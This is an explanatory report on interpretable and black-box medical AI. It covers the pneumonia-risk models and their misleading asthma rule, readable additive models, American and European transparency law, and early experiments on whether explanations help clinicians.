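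The network had eight hidden units and about 600 weights. The other models included a logistic regression with 20 of the 46 findings, another with only nine, and a program that learned if-then rules. The researchers used each model to select the patients most likely to survive, then counted how many of them had died. When they selected about 30% of the patients, every model had an error rate below 1.5%. Whether they selected 10% or 60%, the error rates of the eight models stayed within one percentage point of each other. The researchers estimated that a study would need at least 27,000 patients to show that another model really differed from the main regression, and over two million for some comparisons.

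A rule learner that simply minimises its errors will predict that nearly every patient survives. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes weighting the two kinds of error differently to correct this. When both were weighted equally, the program classified 99% of the test patients as low risk, including 422 of the 451 who died. When wrongly classifying a patient as low risk counted 30 times as much as the opposite error, it classified 1,521 patients as low risk, of whom 15 died, which met the clinicians' target of about 1%. Overall accuracy fell from 90% to 45% because the program now classified most of the survivors as high risk, but it was far more useful for deciding whom to send home.

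### The rule and the decision

The asthma rule does not appear in either of these papers. Caruana, Lou and colleagues gave the detailed account two decades later, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). Rich Caruana had been a member of the original group.

According to this account, the rule described a real pattern in the records. Doctors usually admitted asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that fewer of these patients died than average. Without hospital treatment, their risk of death would have been much higher than other people's.

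Nobody found the rule in the network's weights. The researchers assumed that the network had learned the same pattern, which was reasonable, since asthma was one of its inputs. The logistic regression had learned it too, so a readable model could be just as wrong about asthma. But the researchers could see the negative weight in the regression and change it to zero or a positive number.

They could probably have repaired the network as well, and Caruana and colleagues list several ways to do so, such as retraining it without the asthmatic patients or removing asthma from its inputs. But the group worried that the network might have learned other similar patterns they did not know about. If pregnant women also received unusually aggressive treatment, for instance, the network might have recommended sending them home. The group had planned a clinical trial, and they decided to go ahead only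 with models they could read.

### Predicting deaths and deciding who goes home

The asthma pattern was correct as a prediction but dangerous as advice. A hypothetical group of 1,000 pneumonia patients shows how it can be both.

| Patients | Number | Where doctors treated them | Deaths | Deaths if all had stayed at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With asthma | 100 | Intensive care | 1 (1%) | 15 (15%) |
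| Without asthma, mildly ill | 300 | Ordinary ward | 3 (1%) | 3 (1%) |
| Without asthma, severely ill | 600 | Ordinary ward | 96 (16%) | 150 (25%) |

A good model trained on these records would give the asthmatic patients and the mildly ill patients the same risk, 1%. That estimate is accurate for deaths under existing care, and it would stay accurate for new patients as long as doctors treated them the same way. But if the hospital sent home everyone with a predicted risk of 1% or less, 18 of those 400 patients would die instead of four.

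The hospital needs the last column to make its decision, but its records cannot supply it because no asthmatic patient stayed at home. Hart and Wyatt had worried about faults that a test might miss through bad luck or bad labels. A test would miss this fault even with a million patients and perfect labels. A corrected model that gave asthmatic patients a 15% risk would even look badly calibrated on the test, since only 1% of them had died.

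Cooper and colleagues acknowledged this weakness in their data in 1997, stating that they assumed a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. Randomly assigning patients to home or hospital would have tested the assumption, but they considered this unethical because it would have sent some severely ill people home. They suggested instead randomising which doctors received the program's advice.

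Researchers later tested another pneumonia model in a controlled trial with 1,743 patients. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) reports that giving doctors the model's predictions reduced the use of hospital resources without harming patients. A model that predicts deaths under existing care can therefore be a good guide to changing that care, but a trial is much better evidence of this than the model's accuracy on old records.

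The 2005 study used better data, from 2,287 patients, some of them treated at home. Its "dire outcomes" included deaths, severe complications and emergency admissions to intensive care, for example for respiratory failure. This would have corrected part of the asthma problem, since a patient whom intensive care had saved from respiratory failure would no longer have looked low-risk.

A new network recommended home treatment for 394 of the 686 test patients, and five of those 394 had dire outcomes. Doctors had sent 280 patients home, also with five dire outcomes. The researchers estimated that following the network could save about $1.5 billion a year in the United States, but they assumed that the 132 of the 394 who had been treated in hospital would have done equally well at home. They called the estimate preliminary and wanted an experiment to check it.

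### A model made of curves

Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 patients with a model that anyone could read and edit. It is a generalised additive model, which works out the log odds of death by adding up one term for each finding:

log(p/(1 − p)) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₄₆(x₄₆) + terms for selected pairs

Here p is the risk of death and b is a constant. In an additive model, each f can be any curve that fits the data, rather than only a straight line as in logistic regression, and a doctor can look at it on a graph. The curve for age was flat up to about 50, rose slowly until 66, then climbed steeply until it levelled off around 90.

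The training program fitted the single curves first. It then searched the remaining errors for pairs of findings that mattered in combination, and kept ten of the 1,035 possible pairs. Each pair is displayed as a coloured grid. One grid showed that cancer raised the risk most in the youngest patients. The invented two-finding network from the start of the report, in which each finding reversed the effect of the other, would fit on a grid of four squares.

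The model computes its answer from these graphs, so they are not a post hoc explanation. Adding up a patient's values from the 56 graphs and the constant gives exactly the risk that the model reports.

Asthma also lowered the predicted risk in the new model. The graph for asthma has only two values, one for patients with asthma and one for those without, so it is easy to edit. Suppose an asthmatic patient's other findings add up to a risk of 10%, and asthma contributes −0.5 to the log odds. The predicted risk is then 6.3%. A clinician can set the asthma term to zero, which returns the risk to 10%, or to +0.5, which raises it to 15.5%, without changing the rest of the model.

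Choosing the new value is harder than making the change. The records cannot show whether +0.5 is right, so the value has to come from medical judgement or other data. Setting the term to zero may not remove the whole problem, because wheezing and chronic lung disease often go with asthma, and their curves may also reflect the extra care asthmatic patients received.

The graphs also exposed a quirk in the data. The heart rate curve had a strange shape, and the researchers discovered that no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. The database contained a zero wherever the rate was normal or missing, as it was for 91% of patients.

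### What a readable model costs in accuracy

Much of the argument over opaque models depends on how much accuracy a hospital loses by avoiding them. The pneumonia studies and a larger study of 30-day hospital readmission give some figures, shown in the table as AUCs.

| Model | Pneumonia deaths (14,199 patients) | Dire outcomes of pneumonia (2,287 patients) | Readmission (about 297,000 patients) |
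|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.774 | 0.752 |
| Learned rules | – | 0.851 | – |
| Additive model | 0.854 | – | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | – | 0.783 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | – | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | – | 0.784 |
| Neural network | about 0.86 | 0.863 | – |

The first network's figure is approximate because Caruana and colleagues report only that it beat logistic regression by about 0.02. The group gave up that margin by choosing the regression, and the additive model later recovered nearly all of it.

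The network's lead over regression looks much larger in the 2005 study, but the regression there seems to have been poor. Its score fell from 0.829 to 0.774 when the researchers increased the training set from 800 patients to 1,601, and they suspected that the way they chose its inputs caused the drop. A set of 35 readable rules scored 0.851. The network's lead over the rules could easily have been due to chance, even though the network was an average of ten networks with 15,104 weights each.

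Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must conflict. She argues that simple models usually do as well as complex ones on meaningful measurements, and that being able to read a model can make it more accurate. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. Her team improved performance much more by interpreting the results and correcting the errors they found in the data. The heart-rate curve shows how the same thing could happen in medicine.

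She also points out that complicated models give users more chances to make mistakes. If staff enter 1% of the facts wrongly, about 37% of patients will have at least one error in a model with 46 inputs, compared with about 9% in a model with nine. A doctor who knows something the model doesn't include, such as that the patient lives alone, can adjust a readable risk score more sensibly than an unexplained one.

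*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) adds that black boxes are popular partly because researchers developed machine learning largely for low-stakes tasks such as online advertising, where a single wrong answer hardly matters.

Rudin suggests that the law could forbid a black box for some high-stakes decisions if a readable model performs equally well. Her milder proposal would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. The milder proposal seems easier to apply, because equal performance is hard to establish. On the 1997 estimates, even 27,000 patients might not be enough to distinguish the performance of two models.

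Her position has a price, which she acknowledges. Readable models can take more expertise and computing time to build. One of her group's programs, CORELS, looks for the list of rules that minimises:

(share of training cases that the list gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules)

If λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only if it reduces errors by at least one percentage point. Finding the best list is computationally hard because the number of possible lists is enormous. The resulting list is short enough to read, but the formula measures errors only against the records. The program would therefore add the asthma rule if it improved the predictions enough, and someone would still have to notice it.

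Small differences in accuracy can also matter when a disease is common. The 2005 study estimated that each percentage-point reduction in admissions from emergency departments would save $89 million a year. If a black box allowed more patients to stay safely at home, refusing to use it would be expensive. But an AUC measured on old records is a poor guide to whether more patients could safely stay at home, since correcting the asthma term would make the model safer and could lower its AUC.

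Readable models are harder to build for images, because a separate curve for each pixel of a mammogram would mean nothing to a radiologist. Rudin accepts that deep networks have brought large gains in accuracy on images, but argues that developers can build some interpretability into them without losing accuracy, for instance by having a model base its predictions on similar past cases. Her evidence and the figures in the table date from 2018 or earlier, so they do not settle how readable models compare with the networks of 2026.

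Some researchers share London's view that proof of performance matters more than readability. In Undark's *Unpacking the Black Box in Artificial Intelligence for Medicine* (2019), the computer scientist Regina Barzilay says that networks can detect patterns in mammograms too subtle for the human eye, and asks whether patients should lose that benefit because people can't see the patterns. Isaac Kohane, a physician at Harvard, is more worried that nobody knows the programs' error rates over time.

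Error rates from routine care would not have revealed the asthma problem, because asthmatic patients would have kept receiving intensive treatment. Caruana (2017) made this point in a talk about an imaginary model with excellent data on a million patients and an AUC of 0.95. He said it was still not safe to use until a human expert could understand and edit it. A trial in which doctors followed the network's advice could have revealed the problem, but possibly only after some asthmatic patients had died at home. Reading a model does not replace a trial, but the strongest reason to do it is that it can prevent such deaths before a trial begins.

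### Errors that a reader would miss

The asthma rule was easy to catch because doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The 2015 model also made less obvious errors, giving a lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier and more aggressive treatment. The original group had not recognised either pattern, although they had readable models and were looking for this kind of problem.

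An error is even harder to notice when it agrees with medical knowledge. The model's risk curve for age jumped at about 86. One explanation the researchers considered was that doctors treat patients over 85 differently, which raises their risk of dying. If so, part of the risk the model attributes to age comes from the care these patients received, and a hospital might underestimate how much treatment could help them. Few readers would question the curve, because they expect risk to rise with age.

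This problem is worse in larger models. The readmission model had more than 4,000 terms, too many for anyone to check, so the researchers sorted them by their contribution to a given patient's risk. For one patient, the first six terms suggested a cancer that was responding poorly to aggressive chemotherapy. Such a list could help a doctor understand the prediction, but a fault in a term that seldom ranks near the top could go unnoticed for years.

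Readers can also object to a pattern that is correct. Some of the associations in Baxt's heart-attack network contradicted medical teaching, and a doctor who could edit them might have deleted a real discovery. Caruana and colleagues wanted further investigation before changing the terms for lung disease and chest pain.

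## Laws that require a reviewable basis or an explanation

Rudin suggested forbidding a black box when a readable model performs equally well. Neither the United States nor the European Union has done so, but both have narrower laws that deal with opacity. Under American law, whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates a program as a medical device depends partly on whether a doctor can review the basis of its advice. European law gives people a right to information about some automated decisions, and in 2027 and 2028 it will start to require the makers of many AI systems to help users interpret the output.

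### Competent human intervention

In the 1980s the FDA had to decide whether a program that gives medical advice is a medical device. It published a draft policy in 1987 and revised it in 1989. The draft would have left most decision aids unregulated if they allowed for "competent human intervention" before they affected anyone's health, meaning that a doctor could use clinical judgement to check and interpret the output. A program that suggested an antibiotic to a doctor would meet this condition, but not one that adjusted a drip unsupervised.

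The phrase does not specify what the doctor must be able to check. A doctor could examine a patient and overrule Baxt's heart-attack network without understanding its weights. If that is enough, a black box meets the requirement as easily as MYCIN does. It does not meet the requirement if the doctor must be able to follow the reasoning behind the output.

MD+DI's *Advancing Technologies Put Device Software on the Fast Track* describes a planned FDA policy that would have come closer to addressing the black-box objection. People expected the policy to sort software into three risk tiers and to consider "the clarity of the software algorithm". But the FDA never finished the 1989 draft. According to a later FDA policy transcribed in Innolitics' *2019 FDA Guidance* (2019), medical software became far more common and varied, and the agency withdrew the draft in 2005.

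### The four conditions of the Cures Act

Congress took up the question in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016. Under the Act, decision support software is not a medical device if it meets all four of these conditions:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as an electrocardiograph.
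2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. Its purpose includes letting the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

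Under the old draft, the presence of a competent doctor was enough. The fourth condition also requires the software to give the doctor something to review. The Act uses the word "basis" rather than "reasoning", and a basis could be a clinical trial, a published guideline or a list of the findings that counted most.

The fourth condition makes no difference for software that analyses images, because such software already fails the first. PAPNET and the mammography system in the MASAI trial would both fail the first condition, however well their makers explained them. Many programs that read signals would fail it too. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's guidance on the Act, counts one blood glucose result as medical information but the stream of readings from a continuous monitor as a pattern. A program that analyses just five successive intervals between heartbeats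 is a device even if it only recommends further tests.

### How the FDA reads the fourth condition

The FDA's guidance is not binding, and a developer may satisfy the Act in another way. According to *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), the FDA issued two drafts, then a final version in September 2022 and a revision on 6 January 2026. The FDA reissued the revision on 29 January with a minor correction.

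For software to meet the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling describe in plain language the intended use, users and patients, as well as the inputs and how to obtain them. The description should also cover how the developers built and tested the algorithm, whose data they used and, for each patient, the relevant facts and any gaps, such as a missing test result.

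Hart and Wyatt said in 1990 that reviewers of a black box could examine only its training data and its test performance. Most items on the FDA's list concern these two things, so a developer can supply them as easily for a neural network as for a set of rules. The FDA comes closer to asking for an explanation when it says in the guidance that doctors would benefit from seeing how the software applied its logic to the individual patient.

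The 2026 revision relaxed several points. The table compares it with the earlier version, as transcribed in Innolitics' *FDA Guidance Clinical Decision Support Software*.

| | 2022 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Advice on urgent decisions | Fails the third and fourth conditions | Fails the fourth |
| A single recommendation instead of a list | Fails the third condition | Still fails, but the FDA will not enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions |
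| A risk score for a disease | Fails the third condition | The FDA will not enforce the rules against some scores, such as one for future heart disease |
| How the algorithm works | A summary of its "logic or methods" | A summary of the "general approach", which could include the logic or methods |
| How much to tell the doctor | Inputs, logic or methods, datasets and validation | Background on the underlying sources, with the most useful information first |

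The 2022 version was strict about single answers because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice too readily. It argued that a doctor is more likely to accept a single answer without question than the first item on a list. The 2026 version drops this argument but keeps a related one, that a hurried doctor has no time to weigh other information.

The change in the fourth row matters more for neural networks. Both versions give "AI/ML techniques" as an example of what a developer might name, so even in 2022 a summary could be short. The new wording makes it easier to say only that a network learned from certain records. But the revision also tells developers to avoid overloading people, and a doctor probably won't read ten pages about an algorithm.

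Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the FDA made these changes without asking for public comment, which they call unusual for revisions of this size. The commissioner said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation".

### A reminder and three kinds of network

The FDA's examples of software that is not a device include a program that reminds a doctor to order a blood test for a patient with diabetes. The program looks up the diagnosis and the date of the last test, then applies a practice guideline. A doctor who doubts the reminder can check it against the guideline and the date in a minute.

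Baxt's heart-attack network would be a device. Its inputs included findings that physicians had read from the ECG. The guidance describes a very similar program that uses reported ECG changes and blood tests to identify possible heart attacks. According to the transcript in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), that program fails the third condition because it gives a specific diagnosis and the fourth because the decision is urgent.

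Neither reason concerns opacity. ACORN, Wyatt's readable expert system for chest pain, would probably fail too, because its advice was just as urgent. The 2026 guidance is lenient towards a program that recommends one antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier prescriptions. That program sounds like MYCIN, but a patient with meningitis cannot wait while a doctor works through a history tree.

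A network therefore has a realistic chance of escaping device regulation only if it uses ordinary facts from the record and advises on a decision that can wait. The FDA describes one such algorithm, though it does not specify that it is a neural network. The program reads a woman's record, including the radiologist's report on her latest mammogram, and lists options for follow-up. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites and disclosed its purpose, its users and its overall performance. The FDA still calls it a device, for three reasons:

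- The doctor cannot tell which facts from the record or the report the program considers.
- The doctor does not learn whether the developers tested it on separate data, or how the cases varied by site, breast density and ethnicity.
- The doctor gets no information about the key variables behind a recommendation.

A developer could address the first two in a few pages of documentation, without changing the model. The third is harder for a network, which needs a separate method such as SHAP. The guidance does not discuss whether an approximate explanation is enough or how faithful it must be. For example, SHAP values for the invented two-finding network identify the right findings but do not show how they interact.

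Another example suggests how a program might meet the requirement. The program uses the age and daily step count of a patient with chronic lung disease to list options for follow-up. It passes because it shows the patient's average step count beside those of similar people, explains in plain language how it uses the two inputs, and warns the doctor if many days of step data are missing. But a doctor can keep two inputs in mind much more easily than the pneumonia network's 46.

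A program can also fail the requirement for a reviewable basis even if nothing in it is hard to understand. The FDA describes one that searches a database of clinical studies and ranks treatments for depression. The FDA considers it a device because the doctor cannot read the full studies and is not told which of them best match the patient.

### What happens to a program that fails

Software that fails a condition remains a device, and its maker can still sell it if it meets the FDA's requirements, which depend on the risk. For many devices, the maker has to show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. New kinds of device go through a separate review, and the riskiest devices need the most evidence. In 2024, for instance, the FDA authorised the Sepsis ImmunoScore, an AI tool that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis.

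Under the Act, a developer can avoid FDA oversight by showing doctors the basis of the software's advice, if the software also meets the other conditions. Developers who cannot or will not do this have to satisfy the FDA. That oversight resembles the supervision that Gant, Rodway and Wyatt proposed in 2001, except that showing equivalence to an older product can take much less than the randomised trials they wanted.

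Under the first route, the FDA does not check the accuracy of a program that passes all four conditions, so patients depend on doctors to notice bad advice. Clancey found that physicians often could not justify the rules they followed, which suggests that doctors may not question a rule even when they can review it. Experiments are needed to determine whether review works in practice.

### A secret formula for sepsis

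The first Epic Sepsis Model was a logistic regression whose coefficients would have fitted on a page or two, but Epic kept them secret.

A University of Michigan team independently tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays (Wong, Otles and colleagues, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, 2021). The model raised alerts for 18% of the patients but missed 67% of those who developed sepsis. Its AUC was 0.63, well below Epic's own figures.

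The researchers could measure these failures without seeing the formula, which supports the view that testing matters more than explanation. But the model had been on sale for about three years by then, and a doctor who saw antibiotic orders listed among its inputs might have questioned them much earlier.

Under the FDA's guidance, software should give adequate background "regardless of the complexity of the software and whether or not it is proprietary". The second version of Epic's model is much harder to follow than the first, but Epic could list its inputs, training data and test results just as easily. So for most of the items on the FDA's list, the obstacle is a company's unwillingness to disclose them.

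Openness alone would not have exempted either version from device regulation. Under the guidance, software that analyses a patient's information to detect sepsis and alert a professional is a device, because the alert supports an urgent decision.

### A disclosure rule and its repeal

Another American rule, known as HTI-1, dealt with secrecy more directly. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC, 2024) used it to revise the decision-support requirements for the health-records software it certifies. Certified products support the care delivered by more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians, according to Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency*.

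HTI-1 required developers to give users a set of facts about each predictive tool, often called a model card, so that clinical users could judge whether an algorithm was fair, valid and safe. Healthcare Dive reported that these facts included how to use the tool, its known risks, its inappropriate uses and how the developer maintained it. The rule did not require anyone to explain an individual prediction. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program and Information Blocking* (2026) explains that the duty applied to developers who supplied predictive tools as part of certified software. A hospital that bought a tool elsewhere might therefore not have benefited.

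In December 2025 the government proposed a rule called HTI-5, which would "fully remove" the model cards, in the words of ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* gives two of the reasons: nobody had demonstrated that the cards were clinically useful, and the White House wanted less regulation of AI. The proposal received more than 6,400 comments. The American Hospital Association asked the agency to keep the cards, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*.

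The final version, published on 28 October 2026, dropped many of the proposed cuts but kept this one. It removes all the disclosure requirements for decision support, along with a duty to manage the risks of predictive tools (The Legal 500, *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course*, 2026). It takes effect on 28 December 2026, except for some provisions that take effect on 1 January 2027.

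*ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*, in the National Law Review, reports that the agency relied on developers' accounts that most clinical users did not engage. This is plausible. *Black box medicine and transparency* (Ordish, Brigden and colleagues, 2020) describes a small meeting of clinicians, communication specialists and patient representatives that the PHG Foundation, a British health policy group, held in 2019. The participants broadly agreed that health professionals usually look for an official mark of approval or a recommendation from NICE, the body that assesses treatments for the NHS. Professionals who wanted to know more tended to ask about the training and test data rather than the weights.

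But doctors can rely on someone else's approval of a tool only if that person had the facts. A hospital committee may read a model card once, before buying a tool that hundreds of doctors will use without opening the card. The reports of low interest also came from the companies that had to pay for the disclosures. Hospitals can still demand the same facts in their contracts, though a small hospital may have little bargaining power with a large supplier.

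### Automated decisions under European data law

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. This right has exceptions, such as explicit consent, which are narrower for health data. When an organisation makes such decisions, Articles 13 to 15 entitle the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

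Unlike the Cures Act, these articles protect the patient rather than the doctor. The duty falls on the controller, the organisation that decides how to use the data, which would often be the hospital. The duty doesn't seem to apply to most decision aids, because a doctor makes the final decision.

A 2023 ruling on credit scores has made that less certain. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to grant a loan. If a hospital's staff nearly always followed a risk score when allocating beds, a patient could argue that the score had made the decision. The ruling did not concern medicine, and how far it would help such a patient is unsettled.

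In case C-203/22, decided in February 2025, the Court explained what "meaningful information" requires. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment rated the customer a poor credit risk. Dun & Bradstreet, which had produced the assessment, would not fully explain it, citing trade secrets.

The Court held that the customer was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough. It might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. If a company claims the information is a trade secret, it must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

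A company could not cite commercial confidentiality to refuse an explanation outright. Publishing a network's weights would not satisfy the Court either, because they are too complex to serve as one.

The Court's suggestion about different data works well on the two-finding network. A patient who has x₁ but not x₂ gets a risk of about 99%. The hospital could say that the risk would have been about 1% without x₁, and also about 1% if the patient had both findings. Both statements are true of the network, and together they show the interaction that SHAP values leave out. With 30 findings, someone would have to choose which changes to report, and the hospital might choose the ones that made its decision look sensible.

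### What the AI Act will add

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies its main duties to "high-risk" systems. AI in a medical device is high-risk if an outside body must assess the device before sale, which European device law requires for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. Annex III of the Act lists other uses that count as high-risk.

| | Who has the duty | Who benefits | What it requires |
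|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | The maker | The hospital and its staff | A system transparent enough for users to interpret its output, with instructions that state its accuracy and limits |
| Article 14 | The maker, in designing the system | The people who oversee it | The means to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias and override the output |
| Article 86 | The organisation that uses the system | The person affected by a decision | A clear explanation of the AI's role and of the main elements of the decision |

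Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires a system's instructions to describe any features that help explain its output, but only "where applicable". It does not require an interpretable model. A maker might comply by telling radiologists what a score of eight means and how often mammograms with that score turn out to show cancer, without explaining why a particular mammogram scored eight.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act is the provision that most resembles a patient's right to an explanation, but it covers only the uses listed in Annex III. It does not cover a network that is high-risk only because it is part of a medical device, so a patient whose doctor relied on such a network to diagnose pneumonia would have no claim under it.

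The list includes some medical uses, such as systems for triaging emergency patients and systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for health care. Article 86 would probably apply if a hospital used a heart-attack network to decide whom to see first, but probably not if a cardiologist used the same network on a ward. Even where it applies, the patient must have suffered a legal or similarly significant effect that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

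These rules do not yet apply to hospitals. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed the duties for the uses in Annex III to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in medical devices and other regulated products to 2 August 2028. A patient could hardly use Article 86 before the first date, since it covers only systems that count as high-risk. The 2028 date may not be final, because in December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most of these duties would not apply directly.

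European device law requires clinical evidence but does not expressly require explanations. In *Black box medicine and transparency*, a developers' guide from the same PHG Foundation project, Ordish, Murfet and colleagues (2020) suggest that a developer might need an interpretable model to produce sufficient evidence, but leave this as a question to consider for each product.

### Whether these laws answered the early critics

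The FDA's draft policy appeared before Hart and Wyatt's 1990 paper, so it cannot have been a reply to it. The Cures Act relies on the doctor's own judgement, much like Wyatt and Altman's idea of the doctor as a learned intermediary. But the relevant part of the Act exempts software from regulation, with the doctor's review as a condition. There is no documented link between the Act and the medical critics of neural networks.

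European legislative documents contain more of the critics' reasoning. In 1992 the European Commission wanted the directive that preceded the GDPR to limit automated decisions. It feared that the results of sophisticated software, "and even expert systems", would look so objective that people would give them too much weight and abdicate their own responsibility. This concern covered decisions of every kind and applied to readable programs as much as to opaque ones. The AI Act's preamble gives the opacity and complexity of some AI systems as the reason for Article 13, and says elsewhere that diagnostic systems should be reliable and accurate. The preamble states the critics' concern but does not attribute it to them.

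A better test of these laws is whether they would have exposed the errors the critics feared. Suppose a hospital had used the pneumonia network that probably treated asthma as a sign of low risk. A model card would have listed asthma among the inputs, but not whether it raised or lowered the predicted risk. The accuracy figures Article 13 requires would have looked excellent. But if the hospital had followed the FDA's advice to show doctors the key variables, a doctor might have noticed that asthma was lowering a patient's predicted risk. The kind of answer the Court described would have been even plainer: "If you did not have asthma, the program would have rated your risk as higher."

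But the patient would have had to ask for that answer, and the doctor would have had to read the list of variables before sending the patient home. None of these laws requires developers to search for such patterns in advance.

### The case against requiring explanations

Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care*, argued that regulators should not require explanations of black boxes. They criticized post hoc explanations, in which a second, simpler model imitates the first, because the simpler model's reasons are not the ones the black box used. Several quite different explanations may also fit the same output, and two very similar patients may receive different explanations. A doctor who reads such an explanation may wrongly feel that they understand the network.

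Babic and colleagues also thought that a legal requirement to explain could harm patients, because developers might give up an accurate network that they could not explain. They wanted regulators to focus on whether a system is safe and effective in the hands of its intended users, which generally means clinical trials.

The PHG Foundation's work partly supports them. At a 2019 meeting, developers broadly agreed that in many medical settings an explanation is neither necessary nor sufficient, since a model can be explainable and wrong. Some participants in a later meeting of clinicians and patient representatives doubted that interpretability mattered much and thought reporting a model's errors would do more good. Only seven people attended the first meeting and eight the second, so the meetings show what some informed people thought but not how common those views were.

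Ordish and colleagues concluded that opacity is sometimes a defensible choice. They listed other safeguards developers could use, such as audits, warnings when a patient is unlike those in the training data, a gradual introduction and alarms after release. Such a warning might protect a patient with an unusual heart attack better than an explanation would, because the doctor would know when not to trust the network. But Ordish and colleagues also thought that a doctor may need some account of the output to use a system properly, even when testing has shown it to be safe.

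One reply to Babic and colleagues is that most of the laws do not require the kind of explanation they criticize. The FDA asks mainly for facts about data and testing, and developers can opt for device regulation instead. Article 13 requires output that users can interpret. The objection also does not apply to a model that people can read directly, such as the additive model for pneumonia.

Another reply is that an explanation can help patients who have been refused treatment find out whether the hospital used a wrong fact about them. Regulators can use a trial to learn whether patients do better on average, but a trial cannot reveal an error in one patient's record. If the record wrongly lists a patient as a heavy smoker, the decision may be a mistake even if the network is working perfectly.

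Babic and colleagues' warning still matters where the law requires an explanation, because an unfaithful one could lead the patient to focus on the wrong fact. The Court's phrase "actually applied" seems to rule out a plausible explanation that does not match the program, though it sets no standard for measuring the match. The Court's suggestion of explaining how different data would have changed the result avoids much of the difficulty. A hospital can change one fact, run the network again and report the new result without using a second model. That result will be true of the network even if nobody understands why the network produced it.

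## Experiments on whether explanations help clinicians

The FDA's requirement of a reviewable basis and the AI Act's requirement of interpretable output protect patients only if clinicians use that information to catch bad advice. Physicians in the 1980 survey said they wanted explanations, but the survey could not show whether explanations would improve their decisions. Researchers have since tested this, usually by giving clinicians written cases or medical images and an AI system's advice, with or without an explanation.

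The results of these experiments are easy to misread because explanations may lead clinicians to say they trust a system more, or to agree with it more often, without improving the accuracy of their diagnoses.

### Automation bias and calibrated trust

A radiologist prone to automation bias might see "pneumonia" on the screen and accept it without checking whether the heart is enlarged. People with algorithmic aversion make the opposite mistake and ignore good advice.

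Clinicians with calibrated trust rely on the aid when it is right and not when it is wrong. Researchers can measure this with two rates, both of which would ideally be 100%:

adoption = share of cases in which the clinician switches to the AI's answer, when the clinician was wrong and the AI was right

resistance = share of cases in which the clinician keeps the original answer, when the clinician was right and the AI was wrong

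Someone who always obeys the AI scores 100% on adoption and 0% on resistance.

Explanations can lead a doctor to follow a program more often without making the doctor more accurate. Suppose a doctor and a program disagree about 30 patients, and each is right about 15 of them. Without explanations, the doctor switches to the program's answer in 10 cases and is right in five of them. The doctor keeps the original answer in the other 20 and is right in 10, which makes 15 correct answers in total. With explanations, the doctor switches in 20 cases and is right in 10 of them. The doctor is also right in five of the other 10, so the total is still 15.

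If a program is right in most of its disagreements with doctors, they would become more accurate by deferring to it more often, even if they ignored its explanations. A rise in accuracy therefore does not prove that the explanations helped doctors tell good advice from bad.

### Heatmaps and respiratory failure

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published the best-known experiment in *JAMA* in 2023. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each clinician read nine cases of acute respiratory failure, with the patient's symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-ray, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

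The first two cases came without AI advice, to establish a baseline. In the next six, the clinicians also saw an AI model's predictions. Three of these cases used a standard model and three used a systematically biased one, according to Miliard, in *JAMA research*. The researchers built in the bias deliberately. One biased model, for example, predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or older, according to Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The last case came with advice from an imaginary colleague.

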